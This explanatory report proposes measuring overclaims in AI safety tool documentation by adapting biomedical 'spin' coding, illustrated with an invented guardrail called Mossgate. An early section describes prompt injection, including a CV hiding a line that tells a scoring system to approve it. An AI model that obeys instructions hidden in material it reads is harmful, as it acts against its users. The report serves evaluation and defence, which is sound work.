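# Measuring overclaiming in the documentation and threat models of AI safety tools

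## What counts as overclaiming by an AI safety tool

An AI safety tool is software that limits what an AI system reads, writes or does. Vendors publish these tools with statements about which attacks the tools block, how often, and in what settings. An overclaim is a statement about a tool's protection that is stronger or broader than the evidence supports, whatever its author intended. An underclaim is a statement that is weaker or narrower than the evidence supports. Measuring overclaiming means collecting the statements and the evidence, then judging how far the statements go beyond the evidence.

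A firm that wrongly trusts a tool to stop every hijacking of its AI assistant will give the assistant access to mail, files and payments that the firm would otherwise have withheld.

### An invented product page

Mossgate, the product below, does not exist. Its page and all its figures are invented for illustration.

> Mossgate stops prompt injection. You can add it to any agent framework in two lines of code, and your assistant can then safely read email, web pages and shared documents. In our tests it caught 96% of attacks. The threat model covers outsiders who hide instructions in content your assistant reads. Users who attack their own assistant are out of scope.

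Mossgate is a guardrail, which is software that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and blocks or flags some of them. Many guardrails are classifiers, AI models that judge whether a piece of text meets a set of rules. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's new safety tools*, likened them to extra security gates for the main model. A business might use one to keep a customer service chatbot from being rude, or from revealing how the company decides on refunds.

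An agent framework is software for building AI systems that use tools and take actions, such as sending mail or running commands. Frameworks also come with claims about protection, and whether these hold depends heavily on settings. In *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) audited 40 coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, for ten security mechanisms. Excluding auto-approve, which removes safeguards rather than adding them, 83 of the 175 instances they confirmed were off until the user turned them on. The claim "includes network isolation" can therefore be true of a product that doesn't isolate the network under its default settings.

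In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, so that it acts against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the system treats the line as an order. The weakness is fundamental because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text it is given and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

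The last part of the page is a threat model. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *threat modeling* as risk assessment that models "aspects of the attack and defense sides" of a system or a piece of data. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) sorts attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. A tool's stated threat model is the vendor's account of what the tool protects, against whom, and under which conditions. Mossgate's is short, but unlike the headline above it, it does rule something out.

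### Three rates

Suppose Mossgate's page links to an evaluation report. The vendor hid instructions in 500 English-language emails, and Mossgate caught 480. Its detection rate, the share of harmful inputs or actions that a guardrail catches, is 96%. The vendor also ran 1,000 ordinary emails through Mossgate, which flagged 20. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs or actions that a guardrail wrongly flags, is 2%. At that rate, a company that receives 50,000 ordinary emails a day would have about 1,000 of them held up.

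A guardrail's detection rate and false positive rate rise and fall together. Its classifier gives each text a score, and the vendor sets the threshold, called the operating point, above which the guardrail raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold flags more attacks but also more legitimate mail, and a guardrail that flagged everything would have a detection rate of 100%. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a detection rate published without its false positive rate.

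A detection rate also means little without the name of the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared fifteen prompt-injection detectors at a false positive rate of 1%. On attacks matched to AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents, the best detector caught 82.2% and several caught almost none. Another detector caught 72.2% of those attacks but only 15.2% on a different agent benchmark, and its vendor could truthfully report either number.

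Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, and it describes the whole system rather than the guardrail alone. A tester might connect Mossgate to an email assistant and launch 200 attacks, each meant to make the assistant forward a private file. If six succeed, the rate is 3%. If 30 of the same attacks succeed with Mossgate switched off, then Mossgate prevented 24, and the other 170 would have failed anyway. A vendor who reports only the 3% takes credit for stopping all 194 failed attacks.

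Researchers do not all count this rate the same way, so two reports of "3%" may have different denominators. After each run, Zhu and colleagues use a program to check for several harmful effects, such as a change to a protected file. Their rate is the share of checks that find one, so a single run can count several times.

### Overclaims and their neighbours

People who complain that a safety tool is oversold often confuse four different things: a false statement, an overclaim, an honest claim about a weak product, and silence.

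If Mossgate contains no code for opening shared documents, its promise about shared documents is false, and anyone who inspects the product can show this. In a similar case about marketing rather than safety, the FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Cox Media Group and two other firms falsely claimed to offer an AI-powered "active listening" service. The firms must pay $930,000 in total to settle the allegations.

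The headline "Mossgate stops prompt injection" is a different kind of overclaim because it has real evidence behind it, but only for English email at one operating point. The headline covers every language, web pages, shared documents and any agent framework. Mossgate may well work on web pages, but claiming that it does is an overclaim because nobody has checked. Even if a later test supported the headline, it would still have been an overclaim when the vendor published it. Far more careful documents than product pages have the same problem. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe, judged its headline claim "materially broader" than the argument supporting it.

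The line between the two is unclear. Read literally, "stops" is false, since 20 emails got through. But few buyers read a slogan that literally, so a coder has to decide how much protection a reasonable reader would expect from it. The verb matters a good deal. David C tells buyers to beware of products whose makers claim to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer vendors who understand how they reduce it.

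Some claims are too vague to be either true or false. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check "our agent is safe" as it stands. A checkable claim needs a named policy and version, the actions and period it covers, records obtainable from named writers, and a rule for deciding. An auditor can then find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. In Zhao's constructed example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email". The checkable version covers only emails with attachments, sent in one month, under one version of one policy, and lets a person approve a batch in advance. The content lost in the rewriting is a fair first indication of how much the original overclaimed.

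A tool can perform poorly without its vendor overclaiming. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the detector that did best on one older benchmark caught 2.1% of the AgentDojo attacks. A vendor who published that figure with the test conditions would be offering poor protection against those attacks but would not be overclaiming. The vendor of the 82.2% detector would overclaim by writing "stops prompt injection". This section refers to product quality as delivered protection, meaning the protection a tool gives in a specified deployment, as shown by tests and by inspection of its design. The protection gap is the difference between claimed and delivered protection, so even a strong tool can have a wide gap.

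Silence is the most common of the four, judging by the surveys. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information on 30 widely used agents and found none for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. They wrote "None found" where they had found no information and "None" only where they had confirmed that a feature was absent. Zhu and colleagues also distinguished missing information from confirmed absence. Across 400 pairings of a coding agent with a mechanism, they confirmed the mechanism in 205 and its absence in 83, and left 112 unresolved. More than half of the pairings for closed-source products were unresolved, compared with 16% for open-source ones.

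A vendor who has claimed nothing has not overclaimed, so a coder should record the blank in a separate column. But if Mossgate's vendor reports the 96% and leaves out the 2% of ordinary mail that Mossgate blocks, the omission makes the tool look better than its results justify, and a coder should weigh it as part of the claim.

### Why intent stays out of the measurement

These judgements can be made without knowing what the vendor meant. The same sentence could come from a marketing writer who misunderstood the engineers, copied a competitor's phrasing or set out to mislead, and the buyer faces the same risk in each case. Boutron and Ravaud (2018), in *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature*, concluded that it is "almost impossible to determine" whether a distortion in a medical paper comes from ignorance, habit, unconscious bias or a will to deceive. Vishwarupe,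 Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, apply a similar test to claims about advanced AI models, asking what a claim is likely to be used for, "not what authors intend".

Leaving intent out also makes the work repeatable, since two coders can compare a sentence with a table of results but can only guess at a motive. Coders must ignore reputation for the same reason. Under the codebook in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a scheme for scoring research papers, coders may use only the paper and what it links to, may not infer anything from an author's reputation, and must give the lower score when the evidence is ambiguous. Intent matters to a court and to anyone trying to change vendors' behaviour, but it is a separate question that requires separate evidence.

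### Where the claims appear

Vendors spread their claims over several kinds of document, written by different people for different readers.

| Document | What it usually holds | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Landing page | Short promises, perhaps one headline figure | Buyers drawing up a shortlist, journalists |
| README, the front page of a code repository | Features, installation, a few lines on security | Developers deciding whether to install the tool |
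| Technical documentation | Settings, defaults, known limits | Engineers who configure the tool, auditors |
| Security policy | Which flaws the vendor wants to hear about, and how to report them | Security researchers, customers' security teams |
| Evaluation report | Test material, rates, conditions | Specialist buyers, researchers, standards bodies |
| System card | A developer's account of a model's or agent's risks and tests | Regulators, firms that build on the model |

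Zhao adds procurement answers and incident reports, which outsiders seldom see.

The security policy is easy to overlook. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, draws on a framework in which such a policy states what is in and out of scope and which flaws are eligible. If Mossgate's policy listed missed injections as ineligible, that would seem inconsistent with the claim "stops prompt injection", and a coder who read only the landing page would miss it. The exclusion would not prove the tool weak, since a vendor may simply not want to pay for reports of a known limit.

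Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific system cards for only four of the 30 products they examined. A card for the underlying model leaves out the tools, memory and permissions that the agent's builder added, so a vendor who cites it as evidence about the agent is relying on results from a different system.

### A model from medicine, and what is still untested

Medical researchers have studied a closely related problem called spin, which is reporting that makes results look more favourable than they are, whether or not this is deliberate. Boutron and Ravaud call it a way to distort science reporting "without actually lying", which is very nearly the line between an overclaim and a falsehood. This work is a promising model because a coder compares a paper's conclusions with its own results, and doesn't need to repeat the trial or question the authors. *‘Spin’ in published biomedical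 literature*, a review, notes that studies often call spin "discordance between study results and conclusions". A coder could compare Mossgate's landing page with its evaluation report in the same way. The analogy is weaker when no evaluation report is available, as is usual in the Agent Index, because the evidence then has to come from outside tests and inspection of the design.

Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the open web found no published study that applies a biomedical spin instrument to the documentation of guardrails or agent frameworks. In related work, *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* applies spin coding to machine learning, but in medical papers. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits how academic papers represent AI capabilities. It identifies its closest related work as a 2024 audit of "safetywashing" by the Center for AI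 Safety, which compared claims about AI safety with the evidence behind them across a set of benchmarks. *How (Not) To Write a Software Engineering Abstract* (2025) warns that spin can take many more forms in software engineering articles than the medical studies account for. Product pages probably allow even more, because they have no fixed format.

The complete method is therefore a proposal, assembled from parts that researchers have tested separately. Some of the parts look sound. When two researchers independently rated the coding agents for Zhu and colleagues, their agreement was 0.911 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. That figure excludes every case where either researcher answered "unknown". They were also rating whether a mechanism exists and is on by default, which is a more factual question than whether a sentence promises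 too much. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), which graded vendors' documentation for a different purpose, says that such grading "is judgment" and reports no chance-corrected agreement. We still don't know how well raters would agree on the strength of a claim like "stops prompt injection".

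## How biomedical researchers detect and grade spin

Medical researchers have measured how often two raters agree on whether a paper contains spin. Isabelle Boutron and her colleagues in Paris developed the best-known procedure for detecting it. They made spin easier to detect by choosing papers in which raters know beforehand which claims would be unjustified.

### Picking trials with a known answer

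Before a clinical trial starts, the researchers name its primary outcome, the main measure on which they will judge the treatment. In a hypothetical trial, 100 heart patients get a new drug, another 100 get the standard one, and the primary outcome is hospital admission within a year. Thirty patients on the new drug are admitted, compared with 34 on the standard drug. If the two drugs were equally good, the probability of a gap at least this wide occurring by chance would be about 0.54. This probability is called the p-value. By convention, a result is statistically significant only if its p-value is below 0.05, so this difference is not significant.

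A nonsignificant result doesn't prove that the new drug is no better, since the trial may have been too small to detect a real benefit. But the authors have no grounds for claiming that the drug keeps more people out of hospital. If they claim it anyway, a coder can identify the spin without knowing much about cardiology.

In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010) screened 616 reports of randomized trials published in December 2006. They kept the 72 that compared separate groups of patients and had a clearly identified primary outcome with a nonsignificant result. Two readers appraised each report section by section, using a standard form the team had piloted.

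| Section | Reports with spin (of 72) | Share (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Title | 13 | 18.0% (10.0 to 28.9) |
| Abstract, results | 27 | 37.5% (26.4 to 49.7) |
| Abstract, conclusions | 42 | 58.3% (46.1 to 69.8) |
| Main text, results | 21 | 29.2% (19.0 to 41.1) |
| Main text, discussion | 31 | 43.1% (31.4 to 55.3) |
| Main text, conclusions | 36 | 50.0% (38.0 to 62.0) |

With only 72 reports, the confidence intervals (the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data) are wide. Even so, spin was most common in the abstract's conclusions, which may be all a doctor reads. It appeared there about twice as often as in the main text's results.

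The readers also recorded how each report spun its results. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan, Lateef and colleagues, 2019) applied the same procedure to 93 trials from six leading journals and looked for three strategies. A report of the invented heart trial could use any of them. It could emphasize another result that did reach significance, such as better sleep, or fewer admissions among patients under 60. It could present the lack of a difference as proof that the two drugs work equally well, which a trial of this size can't show. Or it could stress the benefits, with or without stating the result for the primary outcome.

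Everything the authors write about sleep could be true. But a team that measures 20 other outcomes can expect about one to be statistically significant by chance, even if the drugs are identical. Khan and colleagues examined the results sections of trial abstracts and found 13 that focused on secondary outcomes and ten that focused on subgroups.

### Grading the conclusions

The last step is to grade the spin in the conclusions as none, low, moderate or high. Khan and colleagues graded it as high if the authors didn't acknowledge the nonsignificant primary outcome, expressed no uncertainty and recommended no further trials. "The new drug keeps heart patients out of hospital" would be high. "The new drug may keep heart patients out of hospital" would be moderate, because "may" expresses uncertainty. "Admissions did not differ significantly, but patients on the new drug slept better" would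 be low, because the authors acknowledge the main result before turning to a different one.

Teams define high spin differently. Chiu, Grundy and Bero's review of 35 reports on spin, *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, lists a fourth sign, a recommendation to use the treatment in practice, and joins the four with "and/or". One team could therefore grade a conclusion high and another grade it moderate if it recommends the drug but also asks for more trials. Across the reports that graded trials, 30% of abstracts (141 of 474) and 22% of main texts (75 of 346) had high-level spin in their conclusions. Khan and colleagues rated only five of their 93 abstracts high and 30 low, so spin in the leading heart journals seems to be mostly milder. They count 45 abstract conclusions with spin when they describe strategies, but 41 when they assign levels.

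An author can lower a paper's spin grade from high to moderate by inserting "may", and then to low by adding that further trials are needed, without changing the data. The grade therefore measures hedging at least as much as the distance between the conclusion and the results.

### Lists for other kinds of paper

Many papers have no nonsignificant primary outcome to check claims against, so researchers have drawn up other lists. In *A new classification of spin in systematic reviews and meta-analyses was developed*, Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2016) made one for systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a question and often pool their results in a meta-analysis. They identified 39 types of spin from the literature and from discussions among themselves. Of these, 28 can occur in the main text and 21 in the title or abstract, some in both. They sorted the types into three families.

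Misleading reporting means omitting or obscuring information the reader needs. One review included 36 trials, but only eight contributed to the main analysis, and this was left out of the abstract.

A paper with misleading interpretation reports its results but concludes more than they support. A review of albumin, a blood protein given to seriously ill patients, concluded that it "is a safe treatment". Patients who received it had 1.11 times the risk of death of the comparison group, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.28. For patients with burns, the risk was 1.76 times as high, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.78. These results are compatible with no added risk, but also with nearly three times the risk for patients with burns.

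Inappropriate extrapolation is a generalization that the study can't support. A psoriasis review, for example, covered a class of drugs and then drew a conclusion about one of them.

Yavchitz and colleagues also asked members of Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, to sort the 21 types of spin in abstracts by severity, meaning how likely each type was to distort a reader's interpretation. The scale had seven bins, from −3 (less severe) to +3 (more severe). The 122 experts whose answers counted rated unsupported recommendations for clinical practice most severe, with a mean of 1.83, followed by titles that suggest an unsupported benefit (1.43) and selective reporting of favourable outcomes (0.75).

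Extrapolation to a different population or setting ranked only fifteenth, at −0.43. That is a reason for caution in applying the ranking to software, since the worst fault on Mossgate's page is that it extrapolates from English email to everything an assistant might read. The experts' ratings also varied a good deal, with standard deviations of about 1.2 to 1.8, far larger than the gap between most neighbours in the ranking. Only about a quarter of the 476 people invited took part, and they judged descriptions of spin rather than real abstracts. Yavchitz and colleagues also point out that hiding a drug's heart risks seems worse than hiding nausea, though both belong to the same type of spin.

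In a study without randomization, something other than the treatment may explain any improvement, because doctors may have chosen who got the treatment or there may be no comparison group. Abstracts of these studies often use causal language anyway, saying that the treatment caused the improvement. Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues (2015), in *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, coded 128 of these papers from 25 journals and found at least one kind of spin in 84% of the abstracts. Causal language was the most common kind, appearing in 53%.

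To detect causal language, coders mark any sentence that makes the treatment the subject and has it act on the outcome, uses a word such as "effective" or "improve", or includes a phrase such as "this study shows that". A statement that patients improved after treatment passes, because it describes only the order of events. A claim that a drug "increases" oxygen in brain tissue, from a study of seven patients, did not pass. Lazarus and colleagues exempted studies that used certain statistical methods designed to support causal claims.

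The coders rated 48% of the abstract conclusions high for spin, although the scale here considered only uncertainty and whether the conclusion called for further trials. Lazarus and colleagues concede that an abstract may contain an item of spin and still be balanced overall. Their list of spin items is still in use, and *Moderate to high levels of spin in studies* (2026) applied it to research on a shoulder operation.

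### How common spin is

The rates of spin that Chiu, Grundy and Bero collected run from 9.7% of abstracts in a set of lung cancer trials to all ten main texts in a set of defibrillator trials. Much of that spread comes from which papers each team selected. For trials meant to show that one treatment beats another, the median was 60.5% of abstracts when the primary outcome was nonsignificant. For such trials in general it was 16.3%, though that figure is based on only two measurements. The 58% from 2010 is likewise a rate for papers with nonsignificant primary outcomes, not for medical papers in general.

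In *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials*, Singstock, Abdul Khader and colleagues (2026) checked for spin in 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. They registered their protocol before screening any papers. Two reviewers followed a coding manual written beforehand, and a third settled disagreements. They found spin in 25 trials (35%). Spin appeared in 14 of the 22 trials with a nonsignificant primary outcome (64%) and in nine of the 46 with a significant one (20%). The other three trials had stopped early, so their primary outcomes could not be fully assessed.

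The most common spin strategy was optimistic language, such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging". Singstock and colleagues also recorded whether each trial's conclusion matched its primary result, which it did in 63 of the 71 trials. At least 17 of the 25 trials with spin must therefore have had a matching conclusion, so a coder who checked only for mismatches would have missed most of the trials with spin.

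The measured rate of spin also depends on how many types are on the list. In *Spin and reporting quality in systematic reviews of nonrandomized studies*, Galdino-Santos, Elagami and colleagues (2026) checked 26 dental reviews for all 21 types of abstract spin listed by Yavchitz and colleagues, and found spin in 92% of the abstracts. One of the two most common types, found in nine abstracts, was failing to report conflicts of interest, which few people would ordinarily call spin.

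Balogun, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of “Spin” in the abstracts of systematic reviews*, looked only for the nine types of spin ranked most severe. They found spin in 28 of 54 reviews (52%) of shoulder, arm and hand surgery. In 27 of those 28, the authors claimed a benefit despite reporting bias, which arises when favourable results are more likely to be published. That type ranks ninth, with a mean score of −0.12, slightly below the middle of the scale.

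### How often two coders agree

Two coders who tossed coins would agree on about half of all papers, so a raw agreement rate flatters everyone. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders read the same 100 texts, each marks 50 as spun and 50 as clean, and they agree on 80. Observed agreement is 0.80. By chance, both would mark a text as spun 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the time and both would mark it as clean equally often, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the conventional scale that Balogun and colleagues adopted, 0.60 to 0.79 is "substantial" and 0.80 or higher is "almost perfect".

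Khan and colleagues found spin in 54% of main-text conclusions, with a kappa of 0.77 (interval 0.52 to 0.91). If both readers marked spin in about 54% of the conclusions, that kappa means they agreed on roughly 82 of the 93 papers, which is clearly better than the worked case above. Their kappas for the other sections ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, and Balogun and colleagues got 0.76 for spin in the surgical reviews they studied. The same two reviewers reached 0.91 when deciding which full papers met the entry criteria, a more factual question.

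Kappa can also be misleadingly low when nearly all the texts get the same label. For titles, Khan and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.65, although by the same arithmetic the readers must have agreed on about 87 of the 93. Only 11% of the titles had spin, so two people who marked almost every title as clean would agree most of the time by chance. If two coders each mark 90 of 100 texts as spun and agree on 80 of the 100, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is −0.11. A team coding product pages, nearly all of which overclaim, should expect this problem and report the raw counts as well.

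Chiu, Grundy and Bero looked at 34 reports in which researchers had assessed published articles for spin. In 23 of them, the researchers used an instrument they had made themselves, and only 11 of those instruments had been piloted or tested for reliability. In nine reports, the researchers used or adapted Boutron's form.

### How far to trust the coders

Spin coding is subjective, as researchers who do it acknowledge. Lazarus and colleagues attribute this to how heavily the interpretation of a result depends on context. Balogun and colleagues call the process "inherently subjective", even though their kappa showed good agreement between raters.

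The usual safeguard is to have two or more people code independently, as in 27 of the 34 reports that Chiu, Grundy and Bero examined. In 22 reports the coders settled differences by discussion, and in ten a third person reviewed them. Only two teams hid the author, funder or journal from the coders, though a famous name could easily bias them. Many teams also practise before they start coding. Balogun's reviewers calibrated their judgement on ten abstracts, and the coders in the dental study used five reviews from outside the sample.

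These precautions help less than they seem to. A team that settles disagreements by discussion can still agree on a wrong answer. A high kappa shows that two people who trained together apply a form in the same way, but another team might apply it differently. Results for one item, claiming a benefit despite a high risk of bias in the underlying studies, give a rough idea of how much teams may differ. Balogun and colleagues found it in 41% of the abstracts they examined and Galdino-Santos and colleagues in 8%. In *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* (2022), the figure is 4%.

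Reviews of arm surgery may really be that much worse. Balogun and colleagues included only reviews that reported a significant difference, which gives authors more to oversell. But the teams may also have understood the item differently. Nobody can separate the two explanations until several teams code the same papers.

Another remedy is a fixed threshold. Several items on the list mention a "wide" confidence interval, so Galdino-Santos and colleagues counted an interval for a risk ratio or odds ratio as wide when its ends were more than 1.0 apart. This rule settles disagreements between coders, but it can miss spin. The albumin interval for all patients, 0.95 to 1.28, is only 0.33 across, so the claim that Yavchitz and colleagues chose as their model case would pass, except for the patients with burns.

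### Whether spin changes what readers believe

Researchers have to test readers to find out whether the spin that coders mark matters, because even perfect agreement between coders wouldn't show this. *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), known as the SPIIN trial, is the main attempt. The researchers took published abstracts of cancer trials that had a nonsignificant primary outcome and spin in the conclusion (30 of them, according to Boutron and Ravaud) and rewrote each one without the spin. They randomly assigned half of 300 clinicians to read an original abstract and the other half to read a rewritten one. The clinicians had research experience and did not know the hypothesis, and each rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients.

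The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports a mean of 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, a difference of 0.71 (95% confidence interval, 0.07 to 1.35).

This effect is small, at 7% of the scale. Both groups stayed well below the midpoint, so the typical reader of a spun abstract still doubted the treatment. The width of the interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, which makes the difference about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of a spun abstract would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of a clean one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if spin had no effect. The estimate is also very uncertain, since the interval runs from almost zero to nearly twice the estimate.

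The clinicians who read spun abstracts also rated the trials 0.59 points lower for rigor and their own interest in reading the full article 0.77 points higher. Perhaps some of them sensed that something was wrong. They run or review trials for a living, and an abstract usually includes some numbers they can check its conclusion against.

Lay readers of news stories reacted much more strongly. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin”*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) ran three experiments with 900 participants, nearly all patients or caregivers, who rated treatments on a similar scale. Spin raised the mean rating by 1.7 points for stories about laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 for early trials without randomization and 2.3 for later randomized trials, or roughly 0.7 to 0.9 of a standard deviation.

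A buyer who sees one headline figure on a landing page is probably closer to these patients' position than to the cancer researchers'. The larger numbers probably overstate the effect of spin, though. The study's researchers deliberately looked for stories with spin in both headline and text, and when a paper had several such stories, they took the one with the most spin. They also added warnings to the clean versions, such as that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells win approval for patients, so part of the gap may come from the warnings rather than from the removal of spin.

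## Adapting the spin checklist to safety documentation

A guardrail that flags attacks resembles a medical test that flags a disease, because both have a threshold that trades missed cases against false alarms. A guardrail checklist can therefore borrow more from studies of spin in diagnostic research than from studies of spin in drug trials.

### Spin in diagnostic tests

*Overinterpretation of results in diagnostic test accuracy studies*, a conference abstract by Ochodo, de Haan and colleagues, reported spin in 66 of 74 articles (89%). That figure depends heavily on one item, the failure to state a hypothesis in advance, which was found in 85% of the articles. Leaving out the hypothesis is poor practice, but it doesn't in itself make a test look better than it is.

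The full article, *Overinterpretation and misreporting of diagnostic accuracy studies* (2013), distinguishes exaggeration from omission. Two authors independently scored 126 articles from journals with high impact factors. They looked for "actual overinterpretation" and "potential overinterpretation", meaning gaps in reporting and poor methods that make exaggeration easier. They found actual overinterpretation in 39 articles (31%). Of these, 29 had an overly optimistic abstract, ten had a conclusion that didn't match the aim, and eight based their conclusion on selected subgroups. Omissions were far more common. Of the 126 articles, 88% stated no hypothesis, 57% gave no confidence intervals for the test's accuracy, and 43% left the test's intended role unclear.

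Much of the drop from 89% to 31% comes from reporting missing hypotheses separately. The share of overoptimistic abstracts also fell, from 45% to 23%, so the team probably tightened that item too, unless the abstracts in the larger sample were better. A survey of guardrail vendors would also have to decide whether to count omissions as overclaims. If the coders counted every missing false positive rate, they could report a high total without finding any exaggerated statements.

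*Facilitators of spin in clinical studies evaluating performance of biomarkers* covers 164 ovarian cancer studies of biomarkers measured on a continuous scale. In 84 of them, the authors had not set the threshold for a positive result in advance, so they could choose whichever one made the test look best. A guardrail vendor who sets the threshold after seeing the test results has the same freedom.

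### Spin in machine-learning papers

*Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* is closer still, because the products under study are pieces of software. Dhiman, Ma and colleagues read 62 papers from 2019 whose authors had built models to predict the course or risk of cancer. No spin instrument existed for such papers, so the team assembled a form from an earlier scheme for prognostic factors, Boutron's guidance and a reporting guideline. The form covered seven things:

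- use of a suitable reporting guideline
- availability of a protocol
- strong words
- squashed or truncated axes in figures
- unfair comparisons between models
- mismatches between sections of the main text
- mismatches between the abstract and the main text

The coders searched for strong words such as "novel", "excellent", "accurate" and "perfect", then read each one in context to see whether the evidence justified it. In 35 papers (56%) it did not. Reading in context matters just as much for guardrails, because a word search alone would flag "prevents unauthorised payments" even when it fairly describes a setting that removes an assistant's access to the bank account.

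The results did not match the methods in 15 papers (24%, though the abstract gives 27%), usually because the papers included analyses that their methods had not described. Eleven papers recommended using the model in the clinic without evaluating its clinical utility, meaning whether its output would lead to better decisions. A guardrail vendor makes the same mistake when it measures how well a classifier sorts texts and then tells buyers that their assistant is safe.

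None of the 62 papers had an available protocol, so Dhiman and colleagues couldn't compare what the authors had planned with what they reported. *SPIN-PM* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to handle this. Its framework for prediction models, developed by a panel of eight researchers, lists seven spin practices and 14 "facilitators" of spin. A coder first identifies a suspicious statement, then checks whether it conflicts with the study's design or findings. If nobody can check, the statement may still count as a facilitator. Selective reporting is listed as a facilitator because, without a protocol, a coder can't prove that anything is missing.

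Vendors usually publish less than journal authors do, so a guardrail checklist needs the same distinction between "confirmed" overclaims and "unverified" claims. A claim is a confirmed overclaim if it conflicts with evidence the coder has seen, and unverified if the coder can find no evidence either way.

### Matching the parts

The adapted method treats the tool's landing page or README as the trial's abstract, its stated threat model as the protocol, and its evaluation report as the results section. The trial's primary outcome becomes the tool's main threat, which is the attack or harm that the landing page or README most prominently promises to address.

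In the adapted checklist, a safety tool's main threat takes the place of a trial's primary outcome, and this is the weakest match. Trial researchers name one outcome and say how they will measure it, but a headline like "stops prompt injection" doesn't define what counts as stopping it. The vendor's chosen benchmark may not define it either. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviewed 80 AI agent security and safety benchmarks and found that 85% state no verifiable requirements.

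Before opening the evaluation report, the coder should write down what a reasonable reader would think the headline promises, so that the results don't colour the reading. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), a paper on research into the inner workings of AI models, provides a precedent for judging claim and evidence separately. Seven language models rated 186 claims, once for what the method could support and once for what the text asserted. The researchers set the level of agreement they wanted before seeing any data.

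### Eight items

The proposed checklist has eight items, each with an invented example.

1. Headlining an untested threat: "Stops data theft", when the vendor tested only for rude replies.
2. Choosing favourable benchmarks: "Catches 95% of attacks", when the tool caught 60% on another benchmark that the vendor also ran.
3. Omitting false positives or lost usefulness: "Blocks 99% of attacks", for a tool that also blocks a tenth of ordinary requests.
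4. Writing "prevents" where the evidence shows "detects some": "Prevents hijacking", when 12 of 100 attacks got through.
5. Treating the absence of a found attack as security: "Unbroken since launch", when two people spent a weekend trying.
6. Extending results to other models, languages or agent actions: "Protects every agent", after tests on one English-speaking chatbot.
7. Offering a compliance certificate as evidence of protection: "Certified, so your agent is safe", when the auditor checked how staff store passwords.
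8. Placing limitations far from the claim: "Works everywhere" on the landing page, and "English only" on page 40 of the manual.

Security researchers have counted some of these faults in academic papers. *Benchmarking Crimes* (van der Kouwe, Andriesse and colleagues, 2018) checked 50 papers on software defences for 22 testing flaws and found only one paper with none. Most of the flaws concern speed rather than protection, but several also apply to safety documentation. Of the 42 papers that could have used a full set of benchmarks, 69% either used only part of the set without a proper reason or were too vague for readers to tell. Of the 19 papers on defences that could raise false alarms or miss attacks, six contained no test of those errors.

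Six of the 16 papers from 2010 in this literature claimed a contribution that they had not evaluated, but none of the 34 papers from 2015 did. Van der Kouwe and colleagues suggest that authors or reviewers had become more careful. Landing pages have no outside reviewers, so a coder may find a rate of untested claims there closer to the 2010 figure.

Some medical and AI security papers extend their results beyond what they tested. *Systematic review finds "spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (2023) covers 152 studies of machine-learning models for diagnosis and prognosis. Of the 21 abstracts that recommended a model for daily practice, 20 came from studies with no external validation, meaning that they had not tested the model on patients outside the data used to develop it. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviews 72 papers on language models and security.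 More than a fifth drew conclusions about some models from tests on others that did not represent them. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the review found in them.

Failing to find an attack provides some evidence of security, but how much depends on how hard the testers tried. If they make 60 independent attempts and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. That bound applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried, and a real attacker could use a different kind.

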